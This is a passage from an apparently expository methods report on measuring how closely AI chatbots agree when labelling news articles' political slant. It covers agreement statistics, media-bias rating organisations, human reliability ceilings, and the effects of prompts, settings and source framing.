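In the example with models A and B, the mean squared difference is 16 and all of it comes from the shift. Suppose a third model, C, scores the same five articles −1, −2, 2, 1 and 5. Its Pearson correlation with A is 0.87, and the mean squared difference between them is 7.0:

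| Source of disagreement | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1.0 | 14% |
| Stretch | 3.2 | 46% |
| Article-specific | 2.8 | 40% |

By this measure, C is closer to A than B is, but its disagreements are harder to correct. Subtracting 4 from B's scores makes them identical to A's. Giving C's scores A's mean and standard deviation reduces the mean squared difference only from 7.0 to 4.8. The result stays above 2.8 because spreading out C's scores also enlarges its article-specific differences from A.

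The article-specific part includes random variation between runs, which only repeat runs can separate out. It can also include a shift that affects only some articles. If C scored articles about immigration too far right and articles about taxes too far left, the two shifts could cancel in the overall average. Repeating the calculation for each subject would reveal them.

When models give labels instead of scores, a researcher can at least test whether two models use each label equally often. For two labels, the usual method is McNemar's test, which compares the number of disagreements in each direction. In the earlier example, A called 70 articles left and B called 30 left, and in all 40 disagreements A chose left and B did not. The test statistic is (40 − 0)² / (40 + 0), or 40, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. If the disagreements had split evenly, the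 statistic would have been 0.

The Stuart–Maxwell test extends this method to three or more labels. In the balanced example, A used "left", "centre" and "right" 33, 34 and 33 times, and B used them 31, 38 and 31 times. The test statistic is 0.8, well below the 5.99 needed for significance, so there is no good evidence that the models use the labels at different rates.

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) separates tests for differences in how often observers use each category from measures of how well they agree. A significant result on such a test suggests that the models have different thresholds, but it doesn't show that they would agree if their thresholds were the same. Models can also disagree about particular articles when the result is not significant.

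### How precise the figure is

A coefficient calculated from 100 articles would probably differ for another 100. Bootstrapping estimates how much it might differ. The researcher draws 100 articles at random from the original 100, returning each article after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then recalculates the coefficient and repeats the process thousands of times. The range of the middle 95 percent of the results is a 95 percent confidence interval.

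Resampling must draw whole articles, keeping all the models' labels for each one together. Labels for the same article are related, so treating them as separate evidence can make the interval too narrow. The method that Hayes and Krippendorff describe resamples pairs of ratings instead. In their election example, it draws from 239 pairs that come from only 40 articles, and it gives an interval of 0.71 to 0.81 for ordinal alpha. Resampling whole articles would probably give a wider interval.

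Wessel and colleagues kept together all the ratings people gave an article under the same definition of bias. For political bias, alpha was 0.56, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.63. If a sample contains several reports of the same event, resampling events may be safer, because a model that misjudges one report may misjudge the others.

Confidence intervals are especially important when one label dominates. The balanced and centre-heavy examples both have 100 articles and raw agreement of 0.80, but a standard large-sample formula gives an interval for kappa of about 0.58 to 0.82 in the balanced example and −0.13 to 0.30 in the centre-heavy one. The second kappa depends heavily on the two articles that both models called left or both called right. About 13 percent of bootstrap samples would contain neither article, and kappa in those samples could not be above zero.

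To test whether one pair of models agrees more than another on the same articles, a researcher should calculate both pairs' coefficients in each bootstrap sample and take the difference. This is better than comparing the two coefficients' confidence intervals, because those can overlap even when one pair agrees more than the other in nearly every sample.

Many studies instead test whether agreement is significantly better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this test irrelevant to reliability, and Artstein and Poesio agree that it is not enough. With several thousand articles, a kappa of 0.05 could be significantly above zero, but agreement that low would be no reason to trust the labels. A more useful test is whether the whole confidence interval lies above the lowest value the researcher would accept. In the election example, Hayes and Krippendorff estimate about a 1 percent probability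 that the true alpha is below 0.70 and about a 95 percent probability that it is below 0.80.

### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often describe a coefficient in words, usually using Landis and Koch's scale. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* lists the scale's grades as poor for a kappa of 0, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that.

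The cutoffs between these grades, such as 0.60, are conventions, and they stay the same whatever the labels are used for. The grade also depends on the statistic. The balanced example has "substantial" agreement with basic kappa and "almost perfect" agreement with quadratic weights. The centre-heavy example has "slight" agreement with kappa, but its AC1 of 0.78 would count as "substantial" on the same scale.

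Krippendorff's standards are stricter. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes him as saying that researchers customarily require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit even for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio report that he later called 0.800 "a pretty low standard". These limits are also conventions, but they come from content analysis, where researchers draw conclusions from the labels, so unreliable labels can undermine the findings.

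The same result can therefore seem acceptable or unacceptable, depending on the scale. Vlahos and colleagues follow Landis and Koch in describing their alpha of 0.403 as "fair to moderate", but it is far below Krippendorff's lowest limit. They also describe the three weighted kappas between Grok and each of the other models, which range from 0.520 to 0.621, as substantial, but only the highest would qualify on Landis and Koch's scale.

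How closely chatbots need to agree depends on how their ratings will be used. A reader who wants to know the slant of one article needs close agreement on that article, but a researcher comparing the average slant of two newspapers over thousands of articles can tolerate a good deal of random disagreement about single articles, because much of it will cancel out.

| Question | Suitable statistic |
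|---|---|
| How often do two models give the same label? | Raw agreement |
| Do they agree more often than their use of the labels would produce by chance? | Cohen's kappa, with agreement on each label |
| Is kappa low mainly because one label dominates? | Gwet's AC1 beside kappa, with the full table |
| Are disagreements on ordered labels small or large? | Weighted kappa |
| Do several models agree on unordered labels? | Fleiss' kappa |
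| Do several models agree when some answers are missing? | Krippendorff's alpha, with a distance that suits the labels |
| Can one model's scores replace another's? | Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, or interval alpha |
| Do two models put articles in the same order? | Spearman's correlation |
| Do two models' scores differ only by a shift and a stretch? | Pearson's correlation, with the three-part split |
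| Do two models use each label equally often? | Stuart–Maxwell test |
| How much might the result change with other articles? | Bootstrap interval that resamples articles |

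## Which categories and reference labels to compare against

Every agreement figure depends on the categories researchers choose, because the categories determine which judgments count as the same label. A different choice can raise or lower agreement without any change in how the models judge texts.

### How finely to divide the scale

Suppose models A and B sort another 100 articles into five categories.

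| | B: left | B: lean left | B: centre | B: lean right | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: left** | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A: lean left** | 5 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **A: centre** | 0 | 5 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| **A: lean right** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| **A: right** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

They choose the same category for 58 articles, so raw agreement is 0.58. If a researcher merges "lean left" into "left" and "lean right" into "right", another 22 articles become matches and raw agreement rises to 0.80, although neither model has changed an answer. Merging can never lower raw agreement, because labels that matched before still match. Its effect on kappa depends on where the leaning categories go:

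| Categories | Raw agreement | Kappa | Kappa with quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Three, with the leaning categories in left and right | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Three, with the leaning categories in the centre | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Researchers who report three categories should say how they derived them. For some analyses, *LLMs Left, right, and center* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) counted centre-left and centre-right news sources as centrist, which put 71 percent of its 5,877 sources in the centre. Keeping five categories and using weighted kappa avoids the need to merge them.

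A numerical score also shows how close a text is to a boundary. AllSides gives the news agency Reuters −0.8 on a scale from −6 to 6, which makes it "Center", but a shift of 0.2 to the left would make it "Lean Left". Two raters whose scores for Reuters differ by only 0.2 could therefore give it different labels.

A single left-right scale combines economic and social questions, however many points it has. An article that argues for higher pensions and stricter immigration rules is left-wing on the economic question and right-wing on the social one. Three chatbots could call it left, centre and right without any of them misreading it. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (2024) stresses the need to specify which kind of bias is being studied, and notes that most AI assessments of political bias concentrate on the economic scale. Buscemi and Proverbio used separate economic and social scales.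 Wang and colleagues defined an article's lean by how far it matches the views, policies or concerns of Republicans or Democrats. That definition is easier to apply in the United States, but party alignment is different from ideology, because a conservative who attacks a Republican president may help the Democrats without holding any left-wing view.

### What "centre" covers

The middle category causes the most trouble because texts can end up there for unrelated reasons. Otero, Von Wald and colleagues (2024), in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, describe three of them in explaining the ratings of Ad Fontes Media, an American company. A text may favour a centrist position, balance opposing biased positions, or state facts with very little slant. A text with no political content is a fourth possibility. For rent control, the four might look like this:

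- an editorial that recommends a modest cap as a sensible compromise
- a report that gives equal space to the angriest tenants and the angriest landlords
- a two-line notice of how the council voted
- a guide to painting a rented flat

In Baly and colleagues' dataset, "center" means a centrist ideology, and only the editorial clearly fits that definition. A chatbot given no definition could reasonably label all four "center".

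An average near the centre can also come from a mix of left-wing and right-wing content. Ad Fontes analysts found both strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing episodes of "The Joe Rogan Experience", but the podcast's average was slightly closer to the centre than that of the *Wall Street Journal* (Poynter, 2023). Giving every episode the podcast's average label would mislabel the most partisan ones.

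Offering "not political" and "cannot tell" as answers reduces the number of articles labelled "centre" only because no other answer fits. They need to be separate options, because "not political" describes the article, while "cannot tell" means the rater has too little evidence to judge it. For example, a guide to painting a flat is not political, but a chatbot that can see only the first sentence of a paywalled article should answer "cannot tell".

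Researchers must decide how to count "cannot tell" answers. Suppose two models both label the same 80 of 100 articles and agree on 64 of them. Both answer "cannot tell" for another 10, and only one does so for the last 10. Agreement is 0.80 among the 80 articles that both labelled, but 0.74 across all 100 if "cannot tell" counts as a label. A study should report both figures.

### How three organisations produce their ratings

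Most reference labels for American news come from a few ratings organisations, which differ in what they rate and in what they mean by left and right.

AllSides rates outlets and individual writers, and aims to reflect the average judgement of all Americans. Its main methods are editorial reviews, in which six to nine trained reviewers from the left, centre and right examine an outlet's work, and blind surveys, in which members of the public rate articles without knowing the source. Some ratings rest on a single reviewer's assessment, which AllSides calls its lowest level of analysis. Readers can vote on whether they agree with a rating, but their votes can only prompt a new review.

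In February 2026, AllSides (2026) introduced a method in which six reviewers independently rate 15 headlines and 7 articles chosen at random from an outlet's homepage over several days. Its first use moved *The Bulwark* from "Lean Right" to "Left", a change of at least 4.5 points on the 12-point scale. The articles that reviewers cited as left-wing criticized Donald Trump or his administration's policies, so the rating depends partly on whether opposition to a Republican president counts as left. Reference labels can also go out of date quickly. If a dataset copied the old rating, a chatbot that called *The Bulwark*'s articles left-wing would still be scored as wrong.

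Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* describes a weighted score from −10 to 10 for each outlet. The economic and social views that the outlet promotes count for 35 percent each, and the balance of its news reports and the bias of its opinion pieces count for 15 percent each. Reviewers read at least 10 headlines and 5 news stories, and the site's primary editor makes the final decision.

This formula makes the score a poor guide to a single news report, because 70 percent of it concerns the outlet's general views. Media Bias/Fact Check advises researchers to use its ratings only for whole sources. The score can also hide strong views that point in different directions. An outlet that scored −6 on economics, 6 on social issues and 0 on the rest would average 0 and get the label "Least Biased".

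Ad Fontes starts with individual articles. According to Otero and colleagues, at least three analysts score each article for political bias, from −42 to 42, and separately for reliability. They include one who identifies as left-leaning, one as centrist and one as right-leaning. The analysts score the article alone and then compare results. If their scores are within 8 points of each other, the company averages them. If not, the analysts discuss the article and may change their scores. If the scores are still too far apart, a second panel takes over. According to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* page, the company has scored more than 94,600 articles and shows so far.

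These article scores are the closest match to what a chatbot does when it labels an article. The company's outlet scores are less suitable because they give extra weight to unreliable and strongly biased content. Its analysts also read the most prominent articles, which may be more opinionated than the rest. The discussion stage helps catch oversights, but analysts may revise their scores after hearing each other's reasons, so the revised scores can't be used to measure how well they would have agreed independently.

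The organisations do not always agree with each other. Hernandes and Corsi noted that Media Bias/Fact Check placed *The Economist* in the centre, while AllSides and Ad Fontes placed it slightly to the left. GPT-4 labelled it centre-right, on the grounds that it generally supports free markets. GPT-4 was therefore wrong by one step if a researcher uses Media Bias/Fact Check as the reference, and by two if they use AllSides or Ad Fontes.

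### Whether the Baly labels describe articles or outlets

Kennedy and colleagues measured the accuracy of nine models using the dataset that Baly and colleagues built from AllSides. Baly and colleagues describe its labels as judgements of individual articles, and other researchers who have used AllSides labels describe them similarly. *Qbias* (2023) reports that four expert annotators tag each article in the AllSides news roundups, and Chatterjee reports that in-house experts review articles and reach a consensus.

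The article labels may not come from ratings of individual articles. Baly and colleagues attribute them to blind surveys, editorial reviews, independent reviews, outside analysis and community feedback, which AllSides' own methods page describes as ways of rating outlets and writers. Very few of the articles have a label that differs from their outlet's. That would be surprising if someone had judged each article separately, since AllSides noticed that bias varied between articles even in the small sample from *The Bulwark*. Some of the exceptions could come from AllSides' separate ratings of writers, or of news and opinion sections.

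The roundups may explain part of the close match, because editors choose articles from left, centre and right sources to show different views of a story and may prefer articles typical of their outlets. Even so, the labels are best treated as outlet ratings with a few exceptions.

Baly and colleagues tested how this affects a model that reads only the text. They removed authors' and outlets' names from the articles, trained classifiers to predict the labels, and tested the classifiers on 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. The training data included other articles from those outlets in one version but not in the others.

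| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always the most common label) | 41.7% |
| Article text, with the outlets in the training data | 79.8% |
| Article text, with the outlets kept out | 36.8% |
| Article text, outlets kept out, with training that discourages recognising them | 51.4% |
| Profiles of the outlet's Twitter followers, without the article | 62.7% |
| Both article text and followers' profiles, with the same extra training | 72.0% |

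The text classifier, a version of BERT, did well only on outlets it had already seen. In a separate test, it correctly identified which of 73 outlets an article came from 80 percent of the time, using only the text, so it had probably learned house styles rather than politics. Profiles of an outlet's followers predicted the labels better than the best text-only method, although they contain no information about the particular article.

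When the outlet's label is the reference, a chatbot that judges only an article's text is at a disadvantage, because calling a plain report from a partisan newspaper "centre" counts as an error.

A chatbot that recognises an article's outlet has an advantage when the reference label is the outlet's rating. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, gave models only an outlet's name and asked for its political bias. Llama 3 70B matched Media Bias/Fact Check's label, reduced to three categories, for 87 percent of outlets. Always choosing the most common label would have matched 43 percent. The ratings are public, so the model may have learned some of them in training.

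### An early test using only web addresses

Hernandes and Corsi's study, now mainly of historical interest, shows how such recall can leave gaps. They gave a November 2023 version of GPT-4 the web addresses of 5,877 sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. The model could place each source on a seven-point scale from far left to far right, or decline to rate it.

GPT-4 rated only 1,975 of the sources, about a third. For these, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, and the two placed only one source at opposite extremes. But GPT-4 declined to rate obscure sources more often, and among equally popular sources it was more likely to decline those near the centre. The study's regression implies that the odds of declining were about 9 times as high for a centrist source as for a left-wing one, and about 25 times as high as for a right-wing one.

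On their own, the ratings GPT-4 supplied made the press look more polarised than Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings did. Excluding the sources it declined to rate also made GPT-4 look better at separating strongly partisan sources from those at or near the centre. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Hernandes and Corsi found that it scored 0.77 without those sources and 0.54 with them.

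### How closely people agree

Asking people to read the articles avoids the problems of outlet labels, but readers also disagree with each other. In Wessel and colleagues' dataset, they agreed far more on political bias (alpha of 0.56) than on other kinds, such as biased wording and gender bias (0.11 to 0.18). The overall alpha was 0.39.

These figures describe how strong people thought the bias was, on a scale from 1 to 6, not which way it leaned. Two people could both give an article a 5 even if one thought it favoured the left and the other the right. Agreement on orientation could therefore be lower than 0.56, or higher if people find direction easier to judge than strength.

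Ratings also depended on how bias was defined. Political bias, for example, was defined as slant, coverage or framing. For political bias and two of the other three kinds, the definition affected middling ratings more than ratings near the ends of the scale. Adding explanation and examples to a definition raised overall alpha only from 0.35 to 0.40. A rater's own politics made almost no difference once the definition was taken into account, which is some reassurance about panels that are not perfectly balanced.

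People who felt more confident gave more extreme ratings but did not agree more closely with one another. Across the four kinds of bias, ratings from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 with each other, while correlations between the models' ratings and people's were only 0.26 to 0.51.

For their Media Bias Detector, Wang and colleagues show people the model's answer and ask whether it is coherent and sound, rather than having them label articles independently. They reason that even sensible people often disagree about an article's lean, so a mismatch with one person's label would not show that the model was wrong.

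Having people check a chatbot's answers can catch plain misreadings of an article, but it is less suitable for comparing chatbots. If "left" and "centre" are both defensible for the article about the rent cap, a checker may approve whichever one the chatbot gave. Two chatbots could then contradict each other on many articles and both pass. People who have seen a model's answer may also become more likely to choose it themselves, which would favour that model over the others. Independent labels are harder to collect, but they are the only way to find out how much people disagree.

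### The ceiling set by unreliable labels

Disagreement among people limits how well any chatbot can appear to do. Each rating combines a stable judgement with some random error, and the reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that comes from the stable part. If the errors in two sets of ratings are unrelated, only the stable parts can produce a correlation. The highest correlation to expect is therefore:

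highest correlation = √(reliability of the reference ratings × reliability of the model's scores)

Suppose one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.56, the alpha for political bias, and a chatbot's scores have a reliability of 0.90 over repeated runs. Even if the chatbot's stable judgement were identical to people's, the expected correlation between its scores and one person's ratings would be no higher than √(0.56 × 0.90), or about 0.71. If the chatbot gave each article the same score on every run, this ceiling would rise only to 0.75.

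Dividing an observed correlation of 0.60 by the attainable maximum of 0.71 gives 0.85, an estimate of how closely the stable judgements correspond. The same 0.60 would look mediocre against a maximum of 1.

Averaging several people's ratings raises the ceiling:

| People rating each article | Reliability of their average | Ceiling for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
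| 5 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Training and clearer material can also make ratings more reliable, as the high agreement among Dutta and colleagues' three research assistants suggests. But reliable ratings can still be wrong. If all ten people judged the articles by their headlines, a chatbot that did the same would come close to the ceiling, or exceed it if its random errors resembled theirs.

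### Left and right outside the United States

All three ratings organisations use an American scale. AllSides aims to reflect the average judgement of Americans. Ad Fontes defines its categories by the positions of current US elected officials, so its scale shifts when the parties' positions change. Media Bias/Fact Check says its method remains tailored mainly to American politics and warns that terms such as "liberal" can mean something else abroad.

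The same article can deserve different labels in different countries. Tax-funded health care for everyone is a left-wing position in the United States, but in Britain the Conservative Party also supports it. If one chatbot judges a British article by American standards and another by British ones, they may disagree even though they understand the article the same way. A prompt that asks for "left" or "right" should say which country's standards to use.

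Labels for other countries are scarcer. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* mentions a dataset of German news, but most work uses English-language sources. Models also seem to know less about foreign outlets. Mujahid and colleagues found that their models did better on American outlets, and that GPT-4's correlation with Media Bias/Fact Check fell to 0.65 in a mixed group of countries that included the non-English-speaking ones.

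Expert ratings of political parties can relate chatbots' scores to a particular country's politics. One source is V-Party, a dataset from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden. Specialists on each country place its parties on an economic left–right scale and on issues such as immigration. A researcher could have chatbots score statements from several of a country's parties and check whether they put the parties in the same order as the experts. Articles scored in the same way could then be described by their position relative to those parties, such as "between the Social Democrats and the Greens".

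Party ratings cannot replace labels for articles, though. They describe a party's general position at one election, and a party near the centre may hold a radical view on rent. A news report may also quote several parties without endorsing any. The experts' scale can be used to check whether a chatbot applies the local meaning of left and right, but not whether it has classified an article correctly.

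### Whether an article has one correct orientation

Anyone who reports a chatbot's accuracy assumes that each article has one correct label. This is most plausible when a text openly takes sides. An editorial that urges readers to vote for a socialist party because it will nationalise the banks is left-wing, and a reader who calls it right-wing is mistaken. Ad Fontes compares its work to marking essays or judging gymnastics, where trained people with detailed standards can reach similar scores despite their biases. On this view, disagreement mostly reflects poor instructions or careless reading, and better methods should reduce it.

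Wang and colleagues take the opposite view, that people who see an article as biased are treating their own opinion as the truth and judging the article against it. AllSides describes one way this could happen, in which an outlet that Americans on average consider left-wing may look centrist to liberals because it reflects their own views. The article about the rent cap is a milder case, because no fact about it settles whether giving both sides a hearing matters more than quoting only one.

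Each view seems right about a different part of the scale. Clear cases near the ends have a correct label for most purposes, but Wessel and colleagues' results suggest that the labels of articles near the middle depend more on the definition. A precise definition can settle some of these cases, for example by stating whether quoting one side more than the other counts as a lean, but not all of them, given how little the longer definitions improved agreement.

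A reference that records how many readers chose each label can accommodate both views. Suppose ten people read the article about the rent cap, and five call it centre, four left and one right. With a single majority label, "left" and "right" would count as equally wrong. If a chatbot's score is instead the share of readers who chose the same label, "centre" scores 0.5, "left" 0.4 and "right" 0.1.

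The best possible average under this rule is the average share of readers who chose the most popular label. If that is 0.70 across a set of articles, a chatbot that averages 0.65 has done nearly as well as possible. Some of the readers' labels can still be careless, so the researcher should ask readers for their reasons. A chatbot could reasonably agree with four people who call the article "left" because it doesn't quote a landlord, but not with four who answered after seeing only the words "rent cap".

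## How much disagreement comes from the prompt, the settings and the visible source

Some of the disagreement between two chatbots comes from how they were tested. One may have received the whole article and the other only a link, or a small change in the prompt's wording may have changed one chatbot's rating from "centre" to "left". Researchers have to estimate these effects and separate them from the rest of the disagreement to find out how differently the models judge articles.

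### Randomness between runs

A language model builds its answer piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable piece. Suppose two models both give "centre" a probability of 60 percent and "left" 40 percent. At a temperature of 1, their labels would match only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), even though their probabilities are identical. At a temperature of 0, both should always answer "centre", which makes the labels steadier but hides the 40 percent probability of "left".

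Answers can vary even at a temperature of 0. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) had three openly available models rate the political bias and credibility of 47 American and German news outlets. They gave the models only each outlet's name and repeated every prompt ten times at a temperature of 0. The average share of answers that matched the most common one was 0.98 for Mixtral 8x7B, 0.95 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.87 for GPT-OSS 120B.

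The share of runs that give the most common label is higher than the rate at which two runs agree. If nine of ten runs give the same label and the tenth differs, the share is 0.90, but only 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs match, which is 0.80. Inter-model agreement also compares pairs of single answers, so the lower figure is the fairer comparison. Repeat agreement may also be lower for articles than for outlets, because a model can recall a well-known outlet's reputation but has to work out the slant of an unfamiliar article.

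### Small changes in wording

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) tested the effect of wording alone. Liu wrote 20 differently worded prompts for the same task, which was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a person or a place. The format stayed constant and the temperature was 0. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6 to 80.8 percent depending on the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2 to 75.6 percent. On average, GPT-4o mini gave a question the same label under two different prompts about 71 percent of the time.

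Liu also had the models rate how true various statements were, on a six-point scale, and concluded that wording matters less when a task depends on factual knowledge. This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure. The prompts looked almost equally consistent when close ratings counted as partial agreement, but any two prompts gave identical ratings for only 46 to 71 percent of the statements.

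Taking the most common label from several prompts made the results more consistent. In the question-sorting task, agreement between two such votes by GPT-4o mini rose to nearly 0.90 with five prompts per vote and 0.95 with ten. Some of this increase probably comes from overlap, because two groups of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts usually share several.

The order of the options in a prompt can also affect the answer. Brucks and Toubia (2025, *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*) had GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judge how similar things were, and found that the order and names of the options affected their answers. Telling the models that the order was random did not help. Most people who ask about an article's politics probably list "left" first. If one chatbot tends to favour the first option and another the last, they will disagree more often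 than they would based on the articles alone.

These effects vary from text to text. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students answer yes-or-no questions from 14 political science studies about the same texts. For the seven studies where the students agreed most, the paper's figures imply that two randomly chosen models would disagree on about 8 percent of the texts on which the students were unanimous, and on 27 percent of those on which the students split. For most models, small changes to the prompt also altered more answers on the texts that split the students.

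Rewording the prompt should therefore change the labels of openly partisan editorials less often than those of plain news reports. The label of the rent cap article is likely to change because the article gives readers reasons for both "centre" and "left".

### Definitions and example articles

A clearer definition can remove some disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task to add explicit rules for what to include and how to treat mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions. Dropping a definition sometimes changes little, as in Vlahos and colleagues' encyclopaedia study.

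A model may also rely more on a category's name than on its definition. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this by swapping definitions between labels, so the definition of a march might appear under the label "rally". On news reports about protests, Mistral 7B chose the label that fitted the swapped definition 10.75 percent of the time and the original label 55.80 percent.

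This suggests that defining "centre" as a centrist ideology in a prompt may not stop a model from using the label for articles with no obvious slant. But Mistral 7B is small and old, and a swapped definition is stranger than an unusual one, so stronger models may follow the definition of "centre".

Labelled example articles can have a larger effect than definitions. Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral 7B labelled examples similar to each text it had to classify. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, its score rose from 0.548 to 0.774, where 1 is perfect. Randomly chosen examples lowered scores in all 12 comparisons. Copying the most common label among the similar examples, without using the model, produced 74 to 93 percent of the improvement on the two tasks where examples helped substantially.

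If models partly copy the labels on examples in their prompts, giving several models the same examples should make them agree more. Kennedy and colleagues included the same few labelled examples in every model's prompt, which may have increased the agreement they found between commercial models.

Adding examples to the prompt can also make models disagree more. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra, 2025) tested how well three older models labeled news headlines and YouTube video titles as liberal, neutral or conservative. With 12 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on the video titles rose from 64 to 69 percent. Llama 2 improved with four examples but got worse as the number rose to 12.

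### Forced and missing answers

When a prompt allows only "left", "centre" or "right", a model has to choose one even if the article gives too little evidence for any of them. Suppose two models agree on 70 of 80 clear articles, and another 20 articles are unclear. If both models label those 20 "centre", their raw agreement is 90 out of 100. If one labels them "centre" and the other "left", it is 70 out of 100. The labels for the clear articles are the same in both cases, so the 20-point difference comes entirely from how the models label the unclear ones.

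The 2024 test by Buscemi and Proverbio, which required two numbers for every article, could have been influenced by both effects. Nakamura and colleagues warn that putting all unclear texts in one category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

Models also differ in how often they answer. In Wenzel Neves and colleagues' study, Llama always returned a usable rating, but GPT-OSS initially did so only 91.3 percent of the time, and the researchers traced all its missing ratings to refusals. Martinez-Serra and colleagues let their six models skip items that were too vague to classify, but when given the full text, the models other than Llama almost never did.

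An instruction meant to improve the labels can also change which articles get labeled. In *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, Hoxha and Qirici (2026) had Google's Gemma 4 label the tone of 8,358 Albanian news articles as positive, neutral or negative. They then added rules requiring each label to match a numerical score. The share of articles with a label fell from 51.75 to 37.20 percent, while agreement with another automated system rose from 58.72 to 62.34 percent. Agreement may have risen because the rules improved the labels, or because the articles that dropped out were harder to label.

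### Links, headlines and languages

People often paste a link into a chatbot instead of the article, and the chatbot may be unable to open the link or may get only the part above a paywall. Someone who read just the headline and first sentence of the article about the rent cap would learn how the council voted, but nothing about the applause, the nurse or the landlords. Even a reader who would call the full article "left" would sensibly label that fragment "centre".

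Martinez-Serra and colleagues had their models classify the same news pages as political or non-political twice, once from the full text and once from the web address alone. The overall share of each label hardly changed. GPT-4o classified the pages well from their addresses, but most of the other models did worse than with the full text.

However, totals can stay stable even when the labels on individual pages change. The researchers compared labels based on addresses with labels based on text and found no group of models that agreed strongly, even among those that matched human labels best. Two chatbots may therefore disagree just because one opened the link and the other guessed from the address. The problem is probably worse for political orientation, because an address containing "rent-cap-vote" suggests a political subject but gives little indication of slant.

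The language of the prompt mattered less in Wenzel Neves and colleagues' study. They asked every question in English and German, and in two styles, either telling the model to "rate" the outlet or asking for its "opinion". Llama's answers were somewhat more consistent in German, while the other two models' were more consistent in English. The only significant effect of language on accuracy was that GPT-OSS rated outlets' factual reporting more accurately in English. Style had no significant effect on accuracy.

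These effects may be much smaller than Liu's because the tasks differ. A model that remembers an outlet's reputation can give the same answer however someone phrases the question. GPT-OSS mentioned one of the rating sources used in the study, such as AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check, in 1.8 percent of its explanations, so it had evidently learned something about them. Translating a prompt could have a larger effect when the model has to interpret an article, especially if "liberal" means something different in the two languages.

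### Chat products, bare models and silent updates

Researchers usually send prompts to a model through a programming interface, where they can choose a dated version and set the temperature. Someone using a chat app gets the model plus the company's hidden instructions, and perhaps web search and memories of earlier conversations. The app may also send different questions to different models. Its answers may therefore differ from those found in a study of the bare model.

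Web search can make chatbots agree even when they read the article differently. If two chatbots look up the newspaper on AllSides, their labels may match because they copied the same rating. Search can also add a slant. Dai, Cao and colleagues found in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* that AI search tools consistently tended to cite left-leaning sources. A chatbot that reads several of these sources before judging an article may compare it with different material than a chatbot that sees only the text.

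Companies can also change the model behind an app without changing its name. An update can look like a difference between chatbots when researchers test them months apart, or like inconsistency when they retest one chatbot a month later. Using a dated version of a model avoids this until the company retires that version. For an app, the only evidence of an update may be that labels for the same articles change more than they usually do between runs.

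### When the model knows the source

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested how information about a statement's author affects the ratings of four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, setting out its own position on subjects such as vaccine mandates or the war in Ukraine. All four models then rated all 4,800 statements ten times, once with no information about the author and nine times with a named kind of author, such as "a person from France" or another model. This produced 192,000 ratings.

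The ratings ran from 0 for complete disagreement with the statement to 1 for complete agreement. They measure how far a model endorses a statement, not how far models agree with each other. Two models could both rate a statement about public health care at 0.95 while one labels it "left" and the other "centre", or both label it "left" while one endorses it and the other rejects it.

When the author was hidden, average ratings were mostly above 90 percent. The main exception was Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's average rating for Grok's statements was 56.26 percent. The high ratings are less surprising given that the same four models had written the statements as positions they considered right.

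Ratings fell when Germani and Spitale attributed the statements to "a person from China". On international politics, which covered Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza, the average rating fell by 24.43 percentage points for DeepSeek, 14.22 for Grok and 2.64 for o3-mini. Mistral's fell by 4.51, which was not statistically significant. DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason for the 0 was that the statement contradicted China's official position.

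Germani and Spitale suggest that the models' ratings depended on whether a statement fitted the views expected of its author. Grok's rating of a statement supporting universal, publicly funded health care fell from 95 percent to 0 when the author was described as "a person from the USA". Grok's explanation cited the mismatch with the American system. The effect also depended on the topic. On Gaza, DeepSeek's ratings rose by 1.17 points when the author was described as Chinese.

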